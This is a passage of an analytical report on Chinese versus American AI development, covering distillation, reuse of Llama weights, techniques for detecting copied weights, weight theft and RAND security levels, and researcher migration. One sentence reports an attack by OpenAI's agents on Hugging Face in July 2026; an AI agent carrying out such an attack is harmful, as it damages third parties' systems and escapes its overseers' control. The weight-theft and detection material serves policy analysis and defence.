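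Comparing Alibaba with ByteDance would remove part of the compute rule's effect, because both are large companies with access to rented chips. Only Alibaba has been accused of distilling Claude on a large scale. Suppose Alibaba's yearly gain on Epoch's index fell from 14 points to 9 after October 2026, and ByteDance's from 12 to 11. The extra four points would be a rough estimate of what Alibaba lost when it could no longer distil Claude. The estimate could be too low, because ByteDance rents a large cluster in Malaysia and may suffer more from the compute rule. The comparison would also require ByteDance to submit its best models to independent tests. If ByteDance instead overtook the other Chinese laboratories while keeping its ban, that would strongly support the sceptics.

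The effect should appear earlier in new subjects than in old ones. Lambert expects a teacher model's answers to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little experience, and gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. If distillation is central, Chinese laboratories should now take longer to match new American abilities in such fields. Their lag in mathematics and coding should hardly change, because they already have good methods and many sources of examples there. A compute shortage would be more likely to slow progress in every field that needs a lot of training.

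## Foreign model weights: open releases and theft

A laboratory with another model's weights has the trained model itself, whereas distillation provides only the model's answers. Chinese developers have obtained American weights lawfully by downloading open releases, mainly from Meta. They could also steal the weights of closed models, but no company, court or government had publicly confirmed such a theft by early December 2026.

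### What Chinese developers took from Llama

Meta gave approved researchers its first Llama models in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Llama 2 followed in July under a licence that allowed most commercial uses but no military ones. Some Chinese developers copied only Llama's design, while others took Meta's weights and trained them further. Press reports often confused the two.

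01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, copied Llama's design for Yi-34B, which it released in November 2023. Eric Hartford, an independent developer, noticed that the two designs were identical except for the names of two components. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight and restored the original names. In February 2024, *The New York Times* used Yi as an example of how much Chinese AI depended on American technology.

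But 01.AI reported training its own weights from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter per token, training the 34-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Copying the design saved 01.AI some experiments and let customers run Yi with software written for Llama, but it didn't reduce the compute needed for this training. Llama's design was also mostly a combination of published parts, including the rotary encoding from Shenzhen. DeepSeek likewise followed Llama's design closely for its first language model but trained its own weights.

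In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting decisions, by further training a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta had trained the original model on at least a trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²² operations. If the dialogues averaged 500 tokens and the researchers used each one once, their training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, a twenty-thousandth as many.

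ChatBIT therefore owed almost all of its general ability to Meta, but that ability was modest. Joelle Pineau, then a head of AI research at Meta, doubted that so few dialogues could have added much. Meta said the use broke its licence and a single outdated model was irrelevant to China's progress. Meta had an interest in playing down the case, because critics were using it to argue against open releases. But a model with 13 billion weights was far from the frontier in 2024. The case is better evidence that a licence cannot control how people use downloaded weights than that Llama gave China a frontier capability.

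Civilian researchers also built on Llama's weights. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) added about 18,000 Chinese tokens to Llama's vocabulary and continued its training on Chinese text. The original vocabulary had so few Chinese characters that the model often needed several tokens to represent one. Work like this gave Chinese developers usable models before good domestic ones existed.

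By 2025, Llama's weights had only a minor role at the leading laboratories. DeepSeek trained six small models on R1's answers, starting two from Llama's weights and four from those of Alibaba's Qwen. The design of DeepSeek's V4-Pro does not match that of any Llama model, so DeepSeek could not have made it simply by training a Llama model further.

### How to detect reused weights

The quickest check is to compare the configuration files that developers publish with the weights so that other software can run the model. These files list the number of layers, the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model), and the number of attention heads. The table compares Yi-34B with Meta's two closest models at the time.

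| | Llama 33B | Code Llama 34B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Width | 6,656 | 8,192 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 52 | 64 | 56 |
| Heads for keys and values | 52 | 8 | 8 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 32,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |

Meta's matrices don't fit into Yi because the widths differ. This mismatch supports 01.AI's account. Matching configurations would prove little, since many developers choose the same round numbers.

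The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is a second clue. It contains a numbered vocabulary, and two teams working separately are unlikely to arrive at the same 32,000 entries in the same order. Cui and colleagues' models keep Llama's vocabulary intact and add the Chinese tokens at the end, so their origin is obvious. But a shared tokeniser doesn't prove that the weights were copied, because a developer can borrow a tokeniser and train new weights for it.

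The strongest test compares the weights layer by layer. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the corresponding numbers in a matrix from each model, their cosine similarity is

c = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²).

Identical matrices have a similarity, c, of 1. For two unrelated matrices with n random entries each, c is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.0002 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Light further training leaves c close to 1. A copier might add random noise to hide the origin, but even noise as large as the weights, which would wreck the model, lowers c only to about 0.71.

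Shuffling hides copying better, because a copier can reorder the numbers inside a model without changing its answers. A direct comparison with the original then shows a similarity near zero. Investigators can instead compare properties that shuffling doesn't affect, such as each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions.

In 2024, such checks revealed that students at Stanford had copied a Chinese model. They said their model, Llama3-V, rivalled much larger models at understanding images and cost less than $500 to train. Users found that its configuration and code matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Beijing company ModelBest and Tsinghua University had built on Meta's Llama 3. The weights looked like ModelBest's with a little noise added. Llama3-V could also read ancient characters on bamboo strips, which ModelBest had trained its model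 to do using unpublished scans, and it made the same mistakes as ModelBest's model. Two of the students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

Indirect comparisons are less reliable. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI measured how widely the weights varied within each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The two models' patterns across layers had a correlation of 0.927, and the group concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen, which Huawei denied. Models with similar designs and training methods can develop similar patterns independently, so the correlation is much weaker evidence than a match between the weights themselves.

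All these checks need the weights of both models, so outsiders cannot apply them to closed ones such as ByteDance's best Seed models.

### American companies building on Chinese weights

Llama was the usual starting point for open development in 2023, but many American companies now start from Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because the model was good, fast and cheap.

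When the code editor Cursor launched its programming model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention a Chinese base model. A user then found the name of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the model's identifier, and Cursor admitted that it had started from K2.5. The company said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model, and its own training for the rest. Cursor had access to K2.5 through a licensed commercial partner, and Moonshot welcomed the use. If Cursor's figure is right, it contributed far more than ChatBIT's developers did, but it still avoided the cost and risk of pre-training its own model.

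Labs that train their own models also learn from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines Lab, the American start-up whose work on distillation DeepSeek cites, drew on Chinese open models for its own model, Inkling. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, as a teacher for the successor to Llama.

GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped contain the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Open models suit such work because defenders can run them on their own machines, where an outside company's filters can't block questions about hacking.

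These cases make it harder for Washington to restrict Chinese open models without hurting American companies. They are not evidence that the Chinese models are better than the best American ones. Cursor needed weights it could train further, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models.

### What is known about theft

Claims that China has "stolen" American models mostly concern distillation. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* summarises a White House memo of April 2026 that describes the collection of American models' answers. The September advisory from the American security agencies describes the same practice. Neither the memo nor the advisory accuses a Chinese laboratory of taking a closed model's weights.

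In December, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had serious gaps in their defences against state-backed hackers. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that the newspaper had no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

No known incident amounts to such a theft. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and copied details about the design of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that held the models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Weights have also leaked, including Llama's in 2023 and those of an early model from the French company Mistral in 2024, but neither was a closed frontier model stolen by a Chinese actor.

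The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence about the Chinese models people use than about what intelligence services may hold. If a laboratory published stolen weights, the owner could compare them with its own by the methods above. If the laboratory offered the stolen model only as a closed service, the match would be harder to prove, but its measured lag should suddenly fall to almost nothing, which has not happened. A state agency that used stolen weights in secret would produce neither kind of evidence. The owner might also not notice the theft, because it would still have its own copy, or might not disclose it.

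### The Linwei Ding case

The best-known criminal case over AI secrets and China also did not involve weights. Linwei (Leon) Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A later indictment raised the number to over 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its network hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, that planned to reproduce and improve this system.

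On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The US Department of Justice pointed to his application for a Chinese talent programme, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. It said the trial evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

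Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions from the January verdict, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. He found enough evidence of theft but not enough to show that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and about $189,000 in restitution. Ding must also pay a fine, which Business Today puts at $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, at $2,500.

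Google's files could have helped a company with enough chips train many future models more efficiently, though unlike model weights, they could not be run to answer questions. Public accounts of the case do not link the files to any leading Chinese laboratory.

### How well American laboratories protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, sets out the standard scale for the security of model weights. Each of its five levels is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

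| Level | Attacker | Typical size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

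Assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at security level 3 or just below it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, which carried a Reuters summary of a *Financial Times* report. At level 3, a company should withstand a criminal gang but not a determined state service. The sources for the rating are two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

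It does agree with Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's 2025 security standard aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attacks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that no leading developer had reached the level of security needed against top state hackers, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. This admission goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, although it also supports the company's call for more government help. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and pointed to its several layers of protection, without claiming a particular level of security.

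Stricter access rules and tighter handling of research data improve security but slow down a company's own researchers. ynet reports that Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If better security always caused a delay that long, a company with a seven-month lead would lose a fifth of it. Judged by the lead alone, the added security would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing the whole lead by more than about 20 percentage points, for example from 40% to 15%.

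### What a stolen model would be worth

Suppose the best American and Chinese models both improve by g points a month, and China trails by L months. A newly released American model is gL points ahead of the best Chinese one. If a Chinese thief steals that model and only runs it, China's own models catch up with it after gL / g = L months. With a lag of seven months, the advantage from the theft lasts seven months.

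How long a stolen model stays ahead depends on its age at the time of the theft. A model stolen three months after its release would stay ahead for only another four months, while one stolen six weeks before its release would stay ahead for eight and a half. Any time the thief needs to get the model running must be subtracted from these figures.

A thief with good engineers would not leave the model as it was. Z.ai says it improved from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months through post-training alone, and Cursor made a better programming model out of Kimi K2.5. If further training improves the stolen model at a fraction k of the normal pace, home-grown models gain on it by only (1 − k)g points a month, and the advantage lasts

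L / (1 − k) months.

At half the normal pace (k = 0.5), the seven-month advantage grows to 14 months. At the full pace, home-grown models would never catch up with models built on the stolen weights, and China would stay level with the United States. That pace is unlikely to last long, because each further round of post-training on the same base probably yields less, and the laboratory eventually has to pre-train a larger model with its own chips. Roughly seven to 14 months therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the advantage for a capable Chinese laboratory, if ordinary rates of progress continue.

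The weights would also give a laboratory the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, which makes distillation more efficient than distilling from text. No American company could cut off the laboratory's access by closing its account. ProtoThema points out that the thief could run the model without its developer's safeguards.

A thief would still have to pay for the compute to run a stolen model. Grogan notes that training is a large cost incurred once per model generation, while the cost of running a model is continuous. Running takes about two operations per weight per token, a third of what training takes. The example model in the first section trained on 15 trillion tokens, so generating 45 trillion tokens for customers would take as much compute as the whole training run. A busy service can generate that many in weeks or less. Even after stealing the weights, a country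 with a sixth of another's compute could run only about a sixth as many copies of the same model.

If a model could help break codes, a few hundred chips might run enough copies to be valuable to an intelligence service, even if they would hardly affect competition between commercial laboratories. On 2 December, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread.

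### Whether theft would decide a race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast, is the best-known argument that theft could be decisive. In the story, the leading Chinese laboratory is about six months behind in 2026, mainly because it lacks compute. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that roughly triples the pace of its owner's research. By October, China is only two months behind, and American officials fear they will lose if they pause to deal with signs that their newest model is unsafe.

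The theft matters so much in this story because AI does much of the research. Suppose that each month the American laboratory makes three months of ordinary progress and a Chinese laboratory without such a model makes one. If the Chinese laboratory starts seven months of progress behind, it is 19 behind after half a year. Now suppose that it steals the model at the start and, having fewer chips, makes two months of progress each month. It starts level and is only six behind after half a year. The benefit of the theft has grown from seven months of progress to 13, and it keeps growing.

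Even in *AI 2027*, the theft does not put China ahead, but it removes the margin that the United States could have used to slow down. Amodei includes protecting weights in his plan for the same reason. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the scenario to illustrate how leaked weights can wipe out a safety advantage. It draws a different lesson from Amodei's, that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a lead that will vanish within months anyway. Its main evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is weak support because a percentage gap does not measure how many months China lags.

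Sceptics reply that having a model's weights is not enough to build the next one. The weights reveal the network's design, but not the training data, practice environments, failed experiments or the reasons for the developer's choices. A thief who cannot build a successor must steal again when the model becomes outdated.

This argument is good when applied to a small country or a criminal group, but it is less convincing for DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have already built models from scratch. They lack compute more than skill. Stolen weights would give them a model they did not have the compute to train, and they could then use their own chips for post-training and experiments. The argument would apply to them too if they came to depend on stolen models and stopped pre-training their own, but a laboratory that expected to lose access to stolen models would have good reason to continue pre-training.

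Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much the stolen model speeds up research. If the model is useful mainly as a product, stealing it lets a laboratory catch up for a year or so before the benefit fades. If it can do the work of a large research staff, the laboratory's research also speeds up, limited by how many copies of the model its chips can run.

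## Where the researchers come from and where they work

Foreign methods, answers and even stolen weights are useful only to a laboratory whose staff already know how to train a large model. Some observers say China now educates these people itself, while others say its best researchers still go to the United States and stay there. Both sides can cite sound figures because they are describing different groups of people.

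### How to count AI talent

Most studies count researchers who publish at a leading conference, usually NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), which accepts roughly one paper in four. They use the country of an author's first degree as a proxy for country of origin, and the employer named on the paper to identify where the author works. Anyone can repeat such a count, but it misses people who don't publish. A professor who leaves a university to work on frontier models at Anthropic may therefore drop out of the American total. Chinese scientists, by contrast, often need conference papers to win promotion, and Chinese companies publish more of their work, as The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) acknowledges. Conference counts therefore probably overstate China's share of the people who build frontier models.

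Rankings of institutions are an even cruder measure. Mainland China made up about 44% of the total among the top 50 contributors to ICLR, another leading conference, in April 2026, and its universities took the first four places, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). But a list that stops at 50 favours countries that concentrate their research in a few very large universities.

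The author lists on a laboratory's own papers are a better guide to who built a particular model, but they give the inventor of a new attention mechanism the same weight as someone who joined a month before publication. Some lists also include people who aren't researchers, such as the marketing and design staff among the 483 GPT-5 contributors whose education The Economist looked up.

Employment records cover people who never publish, but they are often poor on China. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a database that covers around 800,000 AI workers in 115 countries but excludes China. Such records also define AI work very broadly. BCG's *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) counts 488,000 AI workers in the United States, and Liu's *The returnees* (2026) cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that China is short of more than 5 million AI specialists.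 By comparison, DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors between them. A shortage of people who can install AI systems in banks and factories is weak evidence of whether China can staff half a dozen frontier laboratories.

### What the conference counts show

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, ran the best-known count. For its first tracker, it drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 that NeurIPS accepted in 2019, then looked up where their 675 authors had studied and worked. It did the same for 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from December 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

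| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China, among all authors | 29% | Nearly half | 51% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 58% | 68% |
| Working in China, among Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree | 12% | Not published | 28% |
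| First degree from China, among authors at American institutions | 27% | 38% | About 35% |

China's share of authors grew because it educated more of them and kept more of those it educated. In 2019, 29% of authors had studied in China and 37% of those had stayed, so authors who had done both made up about 11% of the total. If only the share educated in China had risen to its 2025 level, that figure would have reached 19%, and if only the share who stayed had risen, it would have reached 20%. Because both rose, it reached 35%, which is nearly all of China's 37% share of authors in 2025.

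Returnees account for little of this. About three-fifths of the authors with Chinese first degrees went on to graduate study in China. Even if all the others went abroad and 28% of them came back, returnees would make up 11% of this group and about one in six of its members now working in China.

The American share can fall without the United States losing people, because the conference has grown enormously. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives 5,290 accepted papers for 2025, and papers in The Economist's sample had more authors on average than in 2019. Multiplying these figures by each group's share suggests that Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions filled about 900 author places in 2019 and 3,900 in 2025, while people at Chinese institutions went from about 600 to 13,000. These are not headcounts, because one person can hold several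 places, but both groups clearly grew.

The growth also means that a NeurIPS author was a rarer kind of researcher in 2019 than in 2025. The Economist projects that top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one by 2028. That would happen if the ratio kept growing at the same percentage rate as it did between 2022, when it was 0.67, and 2025, when it was 1.16. But the forecast counts conference authors, so it becomes more likely to come true if American laboratories hire researchers and stop them publishing.

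Qian writes that Chinese talent made up 35.7% of top American AI researchers in 2025, a more exact figure than the one in the last row of the table. The Economist's "roughly 35%" measures much the same thing. Qian's figure may come from a study by the think tank Carnegie China that also covers 2022 to 2025, but this is unconfirmed. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports the study's main finding, that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1% to 40.6% while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The study's 2025 figures are two to four points above The Economist's, which suggests that such counts are precise only to within a few points.

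### The top of the field and whole teams

The United States looks stronger when the comparison is limited to more elite researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that in 2022 far more of the most elite, roughly the top 2%, still worked there than in any other country, although China already employed 28% of the wider group. An earlier MacroPolo study, *The Talent*, found few authors at Chinese institutions among the 1% or so of papers that NeurIPS selected for a talk. That has begun to change. In 2025, a team led by a researcher at Alibaba's Qwen wrote one of the three best papers at NeurIPS, according to AI World, which analysed every accepted paper.

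Chinese-born researchers are also most prominent at the top of American teams. When Meta set up its "superintelligence" laboratory in June 2025, a leaked list described half of its researchers as from China. Among all NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35% have a Chinese first degree. Among the GPT-5 contributors, who include marketing staff, only 15% have any Chinese degree. American AI can therefore look more or less dependent on China, depending on which figure is cited.

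### The 87 researchers who stayed

These shares don't show how many people leave the United States each year, which requires following the same individuals over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones, and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

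If the same fraction leaves each year, 87% remaining after six years means that 2.3% leave annually, since (1 − 0.023)⁶ ≈ 0.87. The outflow to China alone is 1.7% a year. Because the sample is only 100 people, the true rate of leaving could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.9%, allowing for sampling error alone. An older study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 91% of Chinese AI students with American doctorates were still in the United States after five years, which implies that 1.9% left each year.

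A constant rate is an assumption. Losses of 1% a year up to 2023 and almost 5% in each of the next two years would also leave 87 people. The study also assigns people to the country where their employer has its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as working at an American institution. The sample does not cover students who would once have gone to America and now stay at home.

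Still, if no more Chinese researchers arrived and the existing ones kept leaving at 2.3% a year, 79% of them would remain at American institutions after ten years. Qian argues that a short slowdown of American AI would hardly affect that number unless Washington or Beijing did something to make people leave much faster.

A few returnees can matter more than their number suggests. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot.

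### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek is the main evidence that China can staff a frontier laboratory from its own universities. A June 2026 study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, published by Stanford's Hoover Institution, traces the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers through V4. Of the 271 whose affiliations they found, 145 (53.5%) had never worked or studied outside China. In the first version of the study, which covered 223 researchers on five papers, the share was 55.2%.

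Career data is missing for the other 85 authors, so the true share with purely Chinese careers could be anywhere from 41%, if none of them had such careers, to 65%, if all of them did. It is probably above 53.5%, because people with short careers and few publications are the hardest to trace and are also more likely to have come straight from a Chinese university.

Eighty of the authors had some American affiliation, but such ties can be brief. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 63% of those with American ties in the first sample had spent just one year in the United States. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 had a degree from outside China, yet only 10 of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have recorded careers entirely in China. Both claims can be true, since some of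 the other 21 may have been abroad as interns or visitors without taking a degree, and Johnston and Zegart may not have been able to trace all of them.

The study's conclusion about American policy is less convincing. Johnston and Zegart report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and they see this as a sign that the United States fails to keep the people it trains. But people who write papers for a Chinese company mostly work in China, and the sample excludes Chinese researchers who trained in America and joined Google. Only a study that starts from people in the United States, like Sheehan and Zhuang's, can measure how many leave.

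Citation counts are also hard to interpret. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in the first study and 681 a year later, but much of the increase came from other researchers citing DeepSeek's own papers. The 80 authors with American affiliations average 4,108 citations, but a few very famous papers can greatly raise an average.

DeepSeek may also be unusual in relying mostly on home-trained staff. Moonshot's founder has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google and Meta, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all hired senior people from American laboratories. DeepSeek shows that a laboratory can reach its level with a mostly home-trained team, but not that the others have done so.

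### Pay, headcount and chips

According to Qian, Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. But Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* quotes a Beijing headhunter whose clients let him match or exceed what candidates earn in Silicon Valley. Both can be true, because a company can pay a few recruits far more than everyone else. If a laboratory pays 300 people equally and then raises ten of them to eight times that salary, its wage bill rises by only 23%.

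Most offers are more modest. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Liu that large Chinese technology firms offer 2–3 million yuan a year (about $290,000 to $430,000) for technical management posts. That salary buys more in Hangzhou than in San Francisco, but Meta offered some researchers packages of $100 million in 2025. Headhunters earn fees when people move, so the lavish Chinese offers they describe are probably not typical.

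DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian, who takes this as a sign of Chinese weakness. The comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic employs many people in sales, policy and customer support, while DeepSeek gives away its weights and sells little. A small staff may also suit a laboratory with few chips, because additional researchers would lack the chips to run their experiments.

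Qian also argues that scarce compute makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers because it limits their freedom to try new ideas. This is plausible for the country as a whole, since China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, but it may not be true for every researcher. DeepSeek had more compute per employee than Anthropic at the end of 2025 if it had more than about 60,000 H100 equivalents, a twentieth of Anthropic's total, though Anthropic also used much of its compute to serve customers.

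The comparison is different again for university researchers, who rarely get much compute anywhere. Zhu Song-Chun left the United States in 2020 after 28 years there and now heads an AI institute in Beijing. According to Liu, he told a friend that China had given him resources he could never have obtained in America.

### Returns, departures and closed borders

Most of the large Chinese companies have hired well-known returnees. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead model research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, joined Tencent as chief AI scientist. Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, went to Alibaba in January 2026. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, reports that recruiters counted more than 30 senior people returning from the United States in a year, up from fewer than ten the year before.

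Thirty people are too few to call an exodus. The 2019 group moved to China at a rate of 1.7% a year, and at that rate a pool of 1,800 senior researchers would produce about 30 returns annually. The size of the actual pool is unknown, and recruiters may have noticed more returns because they were looking for them. The jump from the previous year is still worth watching, because Sheehan and Zhuang published in December 2025 and could have captured only part of it.

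A change in where students apply would have a larger effect in the long run. InfoCom reports that 20% of Tsinghua University's engineers applied to American institutions in 2026, compared with 50% before 2020. Very few foreigners move to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved in the opposite direction, although China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants. China can therefore draw mainly on its own citizens, while American laboratories recruit worldwide.

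Beijing has also begun to stop people from leaving. Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, moved to Singapore in July 2025 and closed its Chinese business. After reports that Meta might buy it, Chinese authorities investigated the deal and reportedly barred the chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. Regulators objected that Manus had taken 40 key technical staff and their data with it. In March 2026 they warned MiroMind, which had arranged for some of its Chinese researchers to work in Japan and Singapore to use computing capacity there. Dai Jifeng, one of its founders, had opposed relocating staff and left the company. Liu also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that since early 2025 the authorities have advised leading AI experts not to visit the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets.

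These limits may keep some researchers in China, but they also give Chinese scientists in California a reason not to go home, since they may be unable to leave again. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told Liu's newspaper that incentives work much better than coercion for keeping talented people.

The United States has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and less pleasant for them to stay. Restrictions on student visas began in 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of academics of Chinese descent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. The Trump administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times.

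American suspicion has some basis, as the Linwei Ding case shows. But limits on students and new hires shrink the supply of researchers for American laboratories and do little to prevent theft by engineers who already have access to secrets.

### Whether China still needs America to train its researchers

The two readings can both be true because they concern different generations. Chinese researchers who were already in the United States by 2019 have mostly stayed, while more of the later students have remained in China, where they can now work on frontier models without leaving. The group in the United States took decades to build up, so this shift will change it gradually.

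The evidence that China trains its own frontier researchers is strong for DeepSeek, and conference counts make the claim plausible for the other laboratories. The evidence is weaker for the very best researchers, because there is no recent public count of the top 2%, and such a count would need to include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who publish little. There is strong evidence that America kept its Chinese talent up to 2025, but we cannot predict from it how many of the next decade's leading researchers will never come to America.

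The total number of AI researchers in each country matters less to China's current lag than either side assumes. A frontier lab needs a few hundred capable people, and China has far more than enough to staff seven. An American advantage in the very best researchers could still slow China down, because a handful of people often decide which experiments to run. But if that were the main constraint, DeepSeek's staff, mostly trained in China, should have had more trouble keeping up.

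### What a returnee can carry

Researchers who change employers take only part of a large laboratory's unpublished know-how with them, because the work is divided among many teams. That knowledge also becomes outdated. Someone who left OpenAI in 2025 cannot know how it trained a model in 2026. Researchers also need colleagues and chips at the new employer to use what they know.

The formula for the compute shortage gives a rough estimate of what hiring from American laboratories is worth. With compute growing fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, each month of delay in learning new methods adds about 0.4 months to a follower's lag. If recruits from American laboratories cut that delay from six months to three, the lag would shrink by just over one month. The gain would last only as long as new recruits kept bringing current knowledge. This estimate treats all methods alike, but a single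 insight that prevented a failed training run could be worth much more.

The returnees' record so far is mixed. Yang brought home research skill, experience and a reputation that attracted staff and investors. He cannot have brought the secrets of OpenAI's reasoning models, because he founded Moonshot in 2023, well before OpenAI introduced them. Tencent says that work on its Hunyuan models picked up noticeably after Yao arrived, but neither Hunyuan nor ByteDance's Seed models had overtaken the best Chinese start-ups by autumn 2026. ByteDance's ban on distillation may have hidden some of the benefit of hiring Wu.

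Better evidence would come from timing. If an unpublished American method appeared in a Chinese laboratory's work soon after someone who had used it arrived, and before other laboratories discovered it, that would suggest the recruit brought it. If recruits' expertise matters, laboratories should also improve most in their recruits' fields. Compared with Chinese laboratories that had similar compute but made no such hire, Alibaba should gain most in reinforcement learning after hiring Zhou, and Tencent in agents after hiring Yao. If a laboratory kept up its pace after its best-known returnee left, his knowledge had either spread to his colleagues or mattered less than his reputation suggested.

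## Whether regulation and censorship slow development

Government regulation can slow an AI laboratory even when it has chips and capable staff. Chinese regulators decide which chatbots the public may use and what those chatbots may say about politics. Chinese models improved quickly under these controls, which many observers in 2023 and 2024 had expected to hold Chinese AI back. The models might still have improved faster under other rules.

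### Four periods of policy

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that the Chinese government loosens its control over technology firms when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. From 2017 to early 2020, the government regulated AI very little. A national plan to lead the world by 2030 prompted cities to compete for AI companies, and censorship kept most large Western competitors out of the Chinese market. Chinese firms became especially strong in face and speech recognition.

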